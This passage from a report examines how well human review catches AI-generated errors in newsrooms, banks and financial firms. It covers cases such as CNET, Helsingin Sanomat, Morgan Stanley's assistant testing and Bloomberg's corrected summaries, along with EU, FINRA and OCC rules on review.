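This calculation is harsh on the editors in three ways. It counts a story as a failure even if an editor fixed four errors and missed a fifth, it assumes that the editors introduced no errors themselves, and it gives every kind of error equal weight. The editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that only a small number of stories needed substantial correction, while several had minor problems such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording. The editors may have done much better on serious errors alone. CNET paused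 the tool, changed the byline on the articles and made the AI disclosure more prominent.

CNET's editors worked with drafts that needed a lot of rewriting, whereas the error at Helsingin Sanomat, a Finnish daily, began with a headline. The paper uses AI tools to filter press releases. On 29 March 2026, one of them wrote a headline linking a defence ministry alert to Russia, which the alert did not mention. The paper then falsely reported that Russian drones had come down in Kouvola, in south-eastern Finland. The editor-in-chief, Erja Yläjärvi, wrote in an apology that the error got through the newsroom's screening and that no journalist noticed it before publication, according to a summary by the news site Verkkouutiset.

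The story was online for only three minutes, but an article blaming Russia for drones in a neighbouring country can do harm in that time. MTV Uutiset reported that at least one of the two drones was Ukrainian. The person handling the alert could have caught the error in seconds by looking for the word "Russia" in the release. But many Finns would have expected the invented detail to be true, so it was probably the least likely to make anyone check.

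Ilta-Sanomat, a sister paper in the Sanoma group, published the same error. When two newsrooms check a story separately, one can notice what the other misses, but here a press-release tool had given both the same false lead, and neither stopped it. Their agreement would therefore have been poor evidence that the story was right.

A case at The Sacramento Bee, a California newspaper, fits less well with the idea that authors make good reviewers. At Bergens Tidende, the reporter's own knowledge of the story might help explain why the paper finds so few hallucinations. The Bee's owner, McClatchy, also relies on reporters' knowledge of their own stories. Its "Content Scaling Agent" rewrites finished articles for different audiences, and the original reporters must review each version. McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool does not add, change or invent facts.

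In April 2026 the Bee used the tool for an article about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, then a member of Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused him. The reporters had reviewed the article but missed the mistake, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The Bee removed the sentence after someone noticed the mistake, but it printed no correction, which CJR calls an apparent violation of McClatchy's policy.

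McClatchy disputes that the article contained an error. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, said that journalists had reviewed the article and confirmed that it was factual. He said an editor thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement, and the paper changed the text shortly after publication. Even by his account, the reviewers had approved an attribution that a colleague found too unclear to leave in. Attributing a statement to the wrong accuser is serious in an article about sexual assault. Other errors from the tool were trivial, such as evening roundups that confused the days of the week.

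CJR suggests that the tool creates extra work, because reporters must now check machine-written copy against their notes for mistakes they would never have made. That may be part of the explanation, but familiarity with the story could also be a factor. Reporters who know which woman said what may read the correct meaning into a sentence that a colleague new to the story would find ambiguous. One incident can't establish this, but it is a reason to doubt that the author is always the best person to check a summary.

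Another possible reason is habit. In CJR's *Can AI Tools Meet Journalistic Standards?*, Sean McGregor, who directs the Digital Safety Research Institute, compares newsroom AI to a self-driving car and argues that once the machine performs adequately, people lose the ability to keep paying attention to it. The article also discusses how much checking would be enough. A journalist who uses AI to analyse 50 pages of documents could read all 50, but that would use up much of the time the tool saved. Reading only the passages the model cites would leave the journalist unaware of anything important it had left out.

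Short AI summaries have caused trouble elsewhere too. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that The Daily Beast tried using AI to write 150-word versions of news stories, and an error got past its safeguards. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Bloomberg has had to correct or remove AI summaries of its own articles. Futurism reported that a union took Politico to arbitration over its use of AI, including live summaries.

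### What published errors leave out

In most of these cases someone outside the newsroom noticed the error first.

| Publication | Error | Who noticed | How long it stood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNET, 2022–23 | Errors in 41 of 77 explainers | Critics, then CNET's own audit | Up to three months |
| Chicago Sun-Times, 2025 | Ten invented books | Readers | At least two days |
| NTB, 2025 | Five reportedly invented quotations | The company in the story | Less than a morning |
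| Ars Technica, 2026 | Invented quotations | The person misquoted | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| Mediahuis, 2026 | False quotations in 15 of 53 posts | A sister newspaper and a freelancer | Up to five months |
| Helsingin Sanomat, 2026 | Drones wrongly called Russian | Unknown | Three minutes |
| New York Times, 2026 | AI summary printed as a quotation | A reader | 17 days |
| Sacramento Bee, 2026 | Accusers' experiences mixed up (disputed) | An editor, according to the owner | A short time |
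| Berlingske, 2026 | Invented experts and quotations | A journalist at another newspaper | Found in under four weeks |

The table is a poor sample of the errors that newsrooms publish, because it heavily over-represents those that outsiders can recognise. A living person can immediately spot a false quotation attributed to them, and a company's staff can tell whether it has a security director, but nobody is as well placed to notice a missing caveat. If Berlingske's article had included no untraceable experts, the quotation that left out the uncertainty might still be online. At CNET, too, the full set of transposed numbers and incomplete company names emerged only through an audit.

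People who notice an error may not report it. Cyca asks about the misquoted source who would rather not confront a powerful newspaper, and about journalists who hope to work for it one day. When someone does complain, the newsroom can change the text without publishing a correction, as the Bee did, and few readers will learn of the error.

The number of public cases therefore depends on how many errors remain after review and what share of those somebody notices and makes public. Suppose two newsrooms each publish 10,000 AI summaries a year. The first leaves errors in 100 of them, mostly small distortions, and outsiders expose 2% of those. The second leaves errors in ten, mostly false quotations, and outsiders expose 20%. Each newsroom has two public cases that year, although the first published ten times as many faulty summaries.

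Case reports also rarely count the outputs that were correct. VG's system handles about 200 new articles a day, or about 73,000 a year. One false headline in a year would be a very good record for a system of that size but a poor one for a newsroom that had used AI for only 20 headlines. Both would look much the same in a list of scandals. A growing list also doesn't establish that newsrooms are becoming more careless. They may be using AI more, and readers and rival journalists may have got better at recognising its mistakes. Press Gazette also invites readers to send in cases it has missed.

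Classifying a case by how its review failed usually means relying on the publisher's account, which outsiders often can't check. Publishers have some interest in how the failure is explained, since saying that a reporter broke a good rule is less damaging than admitting that the procedure doesn't work. The Times declined to tell Cyca which AI tool its reporter had used, or whether it allows AI-generated text in articles if someone has checked it. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that a free press needs to be able to investigate and learn from its own mistakes, and that generative AI threatens that ability because so much about its use in journalism is unknown. Withholding the name of the tool makes it harder for other newsrooms to learn from the error.

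The audits are more informative because each covered a defined set of articles, whether or not anyone had complained about them. CNET found errors in 41 of 77 explainers, NRC found false quotations in 15 of 53 posts, and Berlingske's consultant found no further AI errors in the reporter's other work. But all three audits began after someone had found a mistake, so the shares probably overstate how often newsrooms in general publish AI errors. To estimate that, a newsroom would need to audit a random sample of its AI-assisted articles before anyone complained.

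## Case reports from banks and financial-information firms

Some banks grade a sample of AI answers every day, whether or not anyone has complained, but they rarely publish the results. Most of what outsiders know about how financial firms review AI output comes from interviews with executives, suppliers' marketing, and a few errors in documents that happened to be public.

### From bans to firm-wide tools

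In early 2023, several big banks banned staff from using ChatGPT at work because they worried about hallucinations and plagiarism, according to a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished that December. Morgan Stanley had built its own prototype in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, according to Kaitlin Elliott, who leads the bank's generative AI solutions team. She was interviewed in *How Morgan Stanley deploys AI that actually works* (Mishra, 2025) for a podcast by Scale AI, which supplies AI data and software.

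Morgan Stanley tested an internal chatbot with 1,000 advisers, according to The Decoder's *Morgan Stanley launches OpenAI chatbot for investment advice*, and launched it in September 2023 as AI @ Morgan Stanley Assistant. The chatbot searches about 100,000 of the bank's documents. Advisers ask it about the outlook for interest rates or how to open a retirement account for a client, according to Fortune (2023).

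To guard against hallucination, the bank limited the chatbot to the bank's own checked documents and let it answer "I don't know", for example when an adviser asks about a football match. Both precautions help, but a model can still give a wrong answer based on an accurate document.

By June 2024, 98% of the bank's adviser teams had adopted the assistant. More than 80% of financial firms are adopting AI to some degree, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026).

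### How Morgan Stanley tests the assistant

Early on, Elliott's team asked the prototype how to open a client account. The answer looked good to her, but she wasn't a financial adviser and couldn't tell whether every step was right or whether a critical one was missing. So the team had advisers and their support staff ask questions and grade the answers. They sorted the bad answers by fault (inaccurate, incomplete or invented) and checked whether the tool had cited the right source. Many of the faults came from the document search, before the language model had written anything.

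The team also tried scoring answers automatically. It ran a thousand questions and calculated cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are. Elliott says the result "literally told us nothing". The likely reason is that a wrong answer about opening an account can share nearly all its words with the right one.

The team settled on 500 test questions, which it reran every time it wanted to change the system, for example by adding a search rule or rewording the model's instructions. Replacing the underlying model would also call for a rerun. Rerunning the whole set shows whether a fix for one question has made the answers to others worse. But with a fixed set, a team can spend months improving the answers to those 500 questions without improving the answers to any others.

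The pilot lasted nine months. Elliott says the standard for release was consistently good answers 80% of the time, and defends it by saying that people doing the same task reach 40%. In an early comparison, the bank gave the AI and a human expert an hour each to answer about 25 questions. Only the AI finished, and Elliott says its answers were much better.

The time limit favors the chatbot. An expert who has time to answer only ten of 25 questions, and gets them all right, scores 40% without giving a wrong answer, while a chatbot that answers all 25 and gets 20 right scores 80% but gives five wrong answers.

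At that standard, 200 of every 1,000 answers would have some fault, though many of the faults would be harmless, such as leaving out a minor step. If advisers caught 80% of the faulty answers, they would miss 40. Elliott says the bank can rely more on the human to recognise a bad response when the tool is internal. But advisers often ask the assistant a question because they don't know the answer, which puts them in the position Elliott was in with the account-opening steps. They can check the answer against the cited document if they take the time.

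Since the launch, a team of graders has reviewed a sample of employees' real questions, perhaps a hundred a day. They record whether each answer was accurate and complete, and whether a better source existed. For example, if the assistant keeps returning old articles, the date filter has probably broken. AI graders now help and can check thousands of answers. Elliott considers them about as good as the human graders but gives no figure for how often the two agree.

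Grading 100 answers a day is enough to reveal a serious fault quickly, but it is less useful for detecting small changes. If 80% of all answers are good, the share in a random sample of 100 will usually be between 72% and 88%, so a decline to 75% could take days to notice. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a day's sample has only about a 10% chance of including one. This is a sampling review in which graders see answers after advisers have received them.

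### Meeting notes that advisers edit

Debrief, which turns client meetings into a database note and a draft email, followed in June 2024. The bank planned to give it to about 15,000 advisers, NBC Bay Area reported. One adviser quoted in Morgan Stanley's (2024) announcement says Debrief saves half an hour per meeting. Another reviews and sends the email while the meeting is still fresh in everyone's mind, when mistakes are probably easiest to catch.

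The email also goes to the client, who was in the meeting, but the database note does not. Advisers should review both, but a busy adviser has less reason to be careful with a note that nobody may open for a year. If a client says she wants to retire at 62 and the note lists 67, the mistake does no harm until a colleague uses the note to plan her pension.

A third adviser in the announcement is glad to no longer depend on the team to take notes and record action items. Those handwritten notes were also a separate record that someone could have compared with the summary. The announcement ends with an instruction in small print to "always verify the results of any AI-generated output".

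Whether advisers have time to do so depends on what the bank does with the hours it saves. In *Morgan Stanley's Vince Lumia*, Shaw (2026) reports that Lumia, who runs client segments in the wealth division, said AI may let advisers triple their client loads. An adviser with three times as many clients and the same hours for checking would have a third of the time for each note.

### Bank of America's model judges and samples

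Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's technology chief, described a more automated approach at the 2025 annual meeting of SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association. After one language model answers a question, several others can score the answer for coherence, consistency and relevance, and the software combines their scores. Other measures compare the output with the input and check that the model has used only the bank's own data.

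Coherence and relevance are weak evidence of truth. The false sentence "Operating profit rose to $14 million" is coherent, and it is relevant to anyone who asked about profit. Comparing it with the input is more likely to catch the error.

Because the judges are imperfect, people also grade a sample of, say, 1,000 queries. Gopalkrishnan told SIFMA's audience that 999 right answers would put the bank "in a good place", while 50 invented ones would mean going back to fix the data or the model. He didn't say how many errors between 1 and 50 would prompt those fixes. Even one error in a random sample of 1,000 is statistically compatible with a true error rate as high as one in 180, which would mean many errors across millions of customer contacts.

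The bank uses some outputs without a person checking them first. In its call centres, software transcribes a customer's call, identifies the topic, routes the call to an employee and afterwards files a summary "with no human intervention involved". The next employee to speak to that customer may rely on the summary even if it is wrong.

Gopalkrishnan said the bank's first version of AI meeting notes filled the client database with what he called "AI slop". It transcribed each client meeting and saved the result, although perhaps only four or five points in an hour's conversation mattered and the rest was talk about family and similar subjects. The bank was working on a second version. A reviewer who checked only for false statements might have approved the first one, because an accurate note can still make it hard for the adviser to find the information they need.

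### From chatbots to agents

An AI agent uses other software to carry out a task in several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. By June 2026, 51% of banks surveyed by the consultancy KPMG were piloting agents, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026).

UBS's agents send advisers thousands of alerts a day, for example when an annuity is about to mature. Once an adviser approves a transaction, the agents can execute the trade or transfer the money. This keeps a human in the loop in the strict sense, although an adviser who gets many such prompts may start approving them by habit. At BNY, each "digital employee" has its own login and a human manager, who handles quality control and something like a performance review. This kind of management doesn't require anyone to approve each action.

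JPMorgan published a research note in July 2026 on eight agents, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, that shift money between assets as market conditions change. In simulations covering about two decades, all eight had better risk-adjusted returns than a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. The best added 0.7 percentage points a year. But a language model's training data usually includes accounts of the crashes and recoveries of those decades, so unless the bank corrected for this, the agents may have had some information about what was coming.

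In September 2025 Elliott said Morgan Stanley had not yet put AI in direct contact with clients. By July 2026 the bank was planning to test assistants that talk to clients at any hour. Koren Maranca, its head of AI for wealth management, promised that humans would oversee the agents at all times and that agents would have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. In October the chief executive, Ted Pick, also said people will have the last word on important decisions, according to Ekonomim's *Morgan Stanley yapay zekada çizgiyi çekti*. An assistant that answers clients overnight presumably does so before any adviser has read the reply, so oversight would have to mean something less strict than approving each reply in advance.

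Banks are stricter with other companies' AI agents. Mediafax's *Marile bănci din SUA blochează accesul agenților AI la conturile clienților* reports that Morgan Stanley has blocked them from its platforms. According to The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, Citigroup and Bank of America have restricted these agents' access to client accounts.

### Bloomberg's corrected summaries

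The best-documented errors in financial information come from Bloomberg, which is also a news organisation. By late March 2025, it had corrected at least three dozen AI summaries of that year's articles, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. The Washington Times found that Bloomberg had removed the summaries from at least 20 stories. One summary had wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans.

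Mistakes like these matter more to Bloomberg's readers than to most news readers, because some Bloomberg readers trade on the news and may not read past the bullet points.

In a statement quoted by Siegler, Bloomberg replied that 99% of its AI summaries met its editorial standards, that it publishes thousands of articles a day and that journalists have full control over whether a summary appears. The 99% is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether Bloomberg counted before or after its journalists intervened, and only a count made afterwards would describe what readers saw. Thirty-six corrections would be 1% of 3,600 summaries, or about 40 summaries a day since the start of the year. If Bloomberg was summarising many more articles than that, its journalists must have stopped most of the substandard summaries before publication, or most of them stayed up uncorrected. Some may also have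 failed on style and needed no correction.

### Errors in reports and court filings

Documented AI errors in a bank's own research or letters to clients are hard to find. The closest public cases from 2025 and 2026 involve consultants and lawyers who work in and around finance.

In October 2025 KPMG made false claims about several organisations, including UBS, in a report on AI agents. It wrote that UBS used agents for investment advice, risk management and compliance, on a platform the bank had developed with Microsoft. UBS called this "factually incorrect", according to *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, a Financial Times story carried by Swissinfo. UBS does use agents, so a reviewer with only a general knowledge of the bank could easily have accepted the claim. KPMG removed the report from some of its websites in June 2026 and said it expects staff to follow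 its AI guidelines, which include human oversight.

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, had found the errors. It has also checked reports by two other big accounting firms. It judged 16 of the 27 sources cited in a 44-page EY Canada report to be invented, misattributed or linked to broken pages, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*. It also found false citations in four PwC Middle East reports, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*. GPTZero benefits from publicity about such errors, and a broken link alone doesn't prove that a machine made up the source. The KPMG case is stronger because the Financial Times asked the organisations concerned.

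In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing invented citations and misquoted rulings in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Opposing lawyers noticed the errors, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. Nine days after filing, the firm sent the judge corrections to six documents, 9fin reports. It admitted that it had not followed its own protocols or properly reviewed the citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026).

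### What finance professionals suspect

Few cases are public, so even a poor survey of people inside the firms is useful. Macabacus sells software that finance teams use to build and check models and presentations. In September 2026, it reported that 62% of survey respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The other 38% were confident that none had. Both figures are from Randall (2026), *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*.

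The title of Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026) goes well beyond the finding. It mentions only clients, but the finding also includes errors that reached internal decision-makers. If a managing director spots a mistake in an associate's spreadsheet, the review has worked, yet the associate could truthfully count it as an error that reached a decision-maker. The respondents were also individuals reporting what they believed, and several may work at the same firm.

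Randall writes that 46% of the 62% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". The rest of the 62% presumably had a particular error in mind. They make up about 33% of all respondents if the 46% is a share of this group, but only 16% if it is a share of everyone. Those who chose "probably, but no one noticed" were guessing, because nobody can know about an error that no one noticed. For the same reason, the 38% who were confident can't really have known either.

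Very good review could also produce this result. If someone sends out one AI-assisted document every working day, about 250 a year, and leaves an error in one of every 250, the chance that at least one error gets out in a year is 63%.

Macabacus has a commercial interest in the survey's findings, since its customers are more likely to buy checking tools if they think errors are going undetected. It surveyed its own users and added conversations with clients and prospective customers, so the sample does not represent finance as a whole. The 75,000 figure is its total number of users, not necessarily the number who replied.

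Some other answers are less open to these objections because respondents were describing their own work. For example, 85% said they spend 30 minutes or more checking AI-generated material before it goes to a client, compared with the few minutes that Bergens Tidende's development editor estimated for a short version of an article. Among those who use AI at least weekly, 36% said their firm had no guardrails, meaning no approved tools, accuracy checks or structured review. Among analysts and associates, who often produce the drafts, 43% said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of the senior staff who review them. The senior staff's doubts are mildly reassuring, provided they lead to closer reading.

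American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (2026) reports that Wolters Kluwer, another supplier to banks, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety arrangements. Automation bias came first with 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives, a lack of skills and unauthorised use of AI. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, told American Banker that AI output has become so good that "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should".

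### Why bank errors rarely become public

A mistake in an email to a client is less likely to become public than one in a newspaper, where any of thousands of readers could look up a politician's speeches and ask where a quotation came from. The client may well notice a mistake about their own money, but will normally tell only the adviser, who apologises and sends a new version.

Much of the AI-generated text in finance never reaches a client. Four of the five most common uses are in the back office, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. People may also check internal work less. Morningstar's *Retirement Advisors Draw a Line With AI* describes a case in which the writer asked the model Claude to estimate how much money retirement-plan administrators lose when savers move their accounts elsewhere. The result was good enough for an internal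 projection, but a researcher would have verified it if it had been going outside the company.

Even a client who finds a mistake may be unable to tell that AI made it. The email carries the adviser's name, and advisers also make mistakes without AI. A wrong fee or date looks like a typing error, so it is harder to attribute to AI than a fake expert in a newspaper article. Establishing the cause would require the original draft and a record of the adviser's changes, both of which the bank holds.

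Errors can also go unnoticed for years. If a note overstates how much risk a client is willing to take, the client does not complain until markets fall, and the dispute is then about whether the investments were suitable.

Errors in the consultants' reports and the court motion came to light because outsiders could read the documents and had a reason to check them. GPTZero was looking for invented footnotes, and a law firm on the other side of a case is paid to look for weak citations. Bloomberg's errors can be counted because it tells readers when it corrects a summary. Banks publish some documents, such as research notes and prospectuses, but these tend to get the strictest review. Regulators can inspect private records under supervisory rules that vary by type of document.

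The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that banks make few AI errors. Nor does it show that they are hiding many.

### What a bank's own account can establish

Elliott's interview is good evidence that Morgan Stanley has a testing programme and of how it works. She describes false starts, such as the useless similarity scores, which a purely promotional account would have left out. Gopalkrishnan's remarks about slop are believable for the same reason. The 80% standard is also believable, because a bank inventing a figure to impress people would have chosen a higher one.

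These accounts are much weaker evidence about results. OpenAI sells its models to Morgan Stanley, and Scale AI sells services to companies building and testing AI systems, so both benefit from reporting success. OpenAI and the bank both quote the 98% adoption figure, but adoption does not show that the tool is accurate, because people also use tools that save them time but are sometimes wrong. Wider use of such a tool means that more faulty answers reach advisers.

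Morgan Stanley's 500 test questions and daily grading measure the accuracy of the AI system's answers. Sal Cucchiara, an executive at the bank, said in ThinkAdvisor's *Inside Morgan Stanley's Big AI Test for Advisors* (2023) that having advisers own the generated content "really propels our confidence about the accuracy of responses". That confidence is justified only if advisers catch a good share of the errors, which the tests don't measure. The bank may well be able to measure this, since its graders already identify faulty answers among the hundred or so they read each day and could look up what the advisers who received those answers did next.

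## What rules, codes and labour contracts require of human review

Most of the main rules on AI-written text in the EU and the US require a review, and some also describe what a competent review involves. None sets the share of errors a reviewer must catch, and none would oblige a bank to check what its advisers did with a faulty AI answer.

### The EU's exemption for reviewed text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose the use of AI to write or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

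That wording alone is easy to satisfy, since an editor who opens a summary and clicks "approve" has arguably completed a process of human review. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) are stricter. They define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. For editorial control, someone such as an editor-in-chief must have the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and must use it in practice. Spell-checking, written policies, automated reviews and cursory approvals don't qualify.

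The exemption also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. A newsroom that approves an article and then has AI shorten it for the homepage must therefore review the short version too, or label it.

The European Commission (2026) said in its covering communication of 20 July 2026 that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all translations were ready. The labelling duty could apply before then.

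The duty covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, and investor information on a listed company's website. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm that publishes AI-generated market commentary without substantive human review. The duty doesn't cover an adviser's email to a client or the note in the bank's database, because private correspondence and internal documents don't count as published. Nor does it cover a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. The unreviewed search summaries that The New York Times was testing might also fall outside the duty, if each appeared only to the reader who searched.

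CNET's explainers suggest that the exemption does not guarantee accuracy. Editors there reworked every AI draft, which sounds like substantive review, but CNET later had to correct more than half of the explainers. If the editors also checked the facts, similar articles published in the EU today could probably go without a label. A fact-check still counts if it misses errors, and the guidelines set no limit on how many it may miss.

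An AI label can make readers less likely to believe a story, so publishers have a reason to claim the exemption, and regulators may find such claims hard to disprove. A publishing system can record the same approval whether an editor spent ten seconds or ten minutes on a summary. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI strategy at Czech Television, took part in the working groups for the EU's code of practice on labelling. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, she doubts that the exemption will work well in practice, partly because "it is very easy not to open the citation snippets".

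The Commission also lets media companies qualify through their existing editorial processes. This is reasonable, since few people want officials telling newspapers how to edit, but it means a newsroom whose process misses many errors can keep using it.

### FINRA's rules for brokerages

US brokerage rules cover how a firm supervises its staff, whatever technology they use. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and tailored to its business. The standard applies to the system's design, so a supervisor's missed mistake does not necessarily put the firm in breach. But a firm would struggle to call its system reasonable if it gave one supervisor far more AI-written emails than anyone could read.

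FINRA published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025, with a much longer section on generative AI than the year before, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs to confirm that a tool still performs as expected. Firms might store logs of both, record which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check the outputs for errors or bias. FINRA presents these as practices that firms "may want to consider", so a firm does not break a rule merely by not keeping prompt logs.

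The logs would be valuable for judging a review because they can show what the reviewer changed, but finding what the reviewer missed takes a second check against the source. If a client says she wants to retire at 62 and the model's draft lists 67, comparing the logged draft with the final note shows that the adviser left the number unchanged. Someone has to check the recording of the meeting to learn that the number was wrong.

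A firm may also use AI for the supervision itself, for example to choose which emails a supervisor reads. FINRA says the firm's policies may then consider whether that model is accurate and reliable. The model's accuracy matters because no human reviews the emails it doesn't select.

FINRA lists AI agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk and advises firms to consider where to put a human in the loop, but it doesn't specify which actions need approval. In January 2026, it also warned that agents may act without "meaningful human validation" if firms don't clearly define boundaries and approval steps, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026). UBS's advisers approve each transaction before an agent executes it, but how meaningful that validation is depends on how closely they read the approval prompts.

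### What bank examiners look for

Model risk is the risk of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance to banks on this risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance leaves out generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also unenforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

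The exclusion has some logic, because the guidance covers models that produce quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default, which a bank can later compare with the loans that went bad. A summary of a client meeting contains no such estimate, so someone has to test it by comparing it with the transcript. But the exclusion left the most common use of generative AI in finance without its own model-risk guidance when many banks had already adopted it. The regulators said they planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI.

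In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework that its examiners can use to assess generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that uses this term for AI. Under the framework, controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

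According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework describes a human "on the loop" as well as a human in the loop. The human on the loop monitors the system and must have the authority and practical ability to intervene. The term is useful for arrangements such as BNY's, where a manager looks after a "digital employee" without approving each action.

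Examiners may also consider whether a reviewer has the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or stop something. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* adds that approving large volumes, or having too little time to intervene, may weaken oversight. These criteria cover more of what a review needs to work than most rules do, but an expert with plenty of time can still miss a mistake.

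Under the heading "Assurance", the framework also directs examiners to look for evidence that a bank's controls continue to operate effectively. Human review is one of those controls, so an examiner could reasonably ask how many errors the reviewers catch, which a list of approvals would not show.

However, the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document. It states in a footnote that the content "has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", but does not report what the reviewer found.

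State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published its own AI framework in September 2026. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. Like the OCC's framework, it relies mostly on existing risk management principles, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

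Unenforceable guidance can still influence banks, because banks have to answer examiners' questions. By June, AI came up in every bank examination, according to one of the unnamed sources in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Examiners were asking about guardrails and human oversight but not yet prescribing either. By October, they were asking whether people were still involved in key decisions and how a bank could shut down an autonomous system, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank could answer both questions fully without knowing how often its reviewers miss errors.

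### How newsroom codes differ

Newsrooms write their own codes, and usually no outside examiner checks whether staff follow them. The Financial Times nearly bans AI-written text. The Wall Street Journal instead requires people to review AI output, and Ars Technica has a specific rule about quotations, where its own reporter's use of AI went wrong.

A near-ban leaves few AI drafts to review, so the quality of the reviewers matters little. But it restricts only the use of AI to write text. The New York Times printed its false Poilievre quotation in an article by a journalist who had used AI for research, which a ban on AI-written articles might not have covered. Berlingske's guidelines forbade using AI to write articles, but its reporter ignored them.

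A review rule lets a newsroom save time with AI, but how well the rule works depends on the reviewer. Reporters at The Sacramento Bee did the review that the paper's owner requires, and a disputed sentence about Eric Swalwell's accusers still appeared.

Rules about quotations are much narrower, so they are easier to enforce. An editor can ask for the recording or document and compare the words in a minute or so. But these rules don't cover anything outside the quotation marks, so they would not have prevented CNET's compound interest error or the "Russian" drones in Helsingin Sanomat.

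In many newsrooms, journalists use tools such as ChatGPT without any code. The Reuters Institute interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries for an article on AI governance, and found that nearly every newsroom still treated human oversight as its main safeguard. The article also cites a study of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA, in which efficiency was the most common measure of success with AI and 42% reported time saved. A newsroom that measures only the time it saves will treat careful checking as lost time and overlook the errors it prevents.

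Sannuta Raghu, head of AI at the Indian news site Scroll, says that staff are tiring because they have to go over AI-assisted text with a "fine-tooth comb", including material they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing. Scroll therefore has an unusual rule limiting how much AI-assisted output they are expected to review. Such a limit probably helps reviewers catch more errors than another instruction to be careful would, although Scroll's experience alone can't establish that.

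Contracts with suppliers can also help. Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the US, negotiated regular automated testing with the company that built its chatbot for migrants, and runs its own evaluations every two weeks. Both test the chatbot rather than the people who oversee it, but their results can be compared over time.

### The Politico arbitration

A newsroom can usually rewrite its own code at will, but a union contract binds the publisher until both sides agree to change it. Journalists at Politico successfully used their union contract to challenge two AI tools.

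The PEN Guild represents more than 270 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. Its first contract, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also comply with Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025).

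The first tool, Live Summaries, covered the 2024 Democratic National Convention and that year's vice-presidential debate. Politico published the summaries near the top of its homepage without human editing and outside its normal publishing system. According to Talking Biz News, the union alleged that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and misattributed political actions. The union also complained that the company quietly removed such errors without following its usual corrections process.

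The second tool, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote reports of about 500 words for subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's service for policy professionals. The reports had headlines and cited articles by Politico's journalists, but no editor read them.

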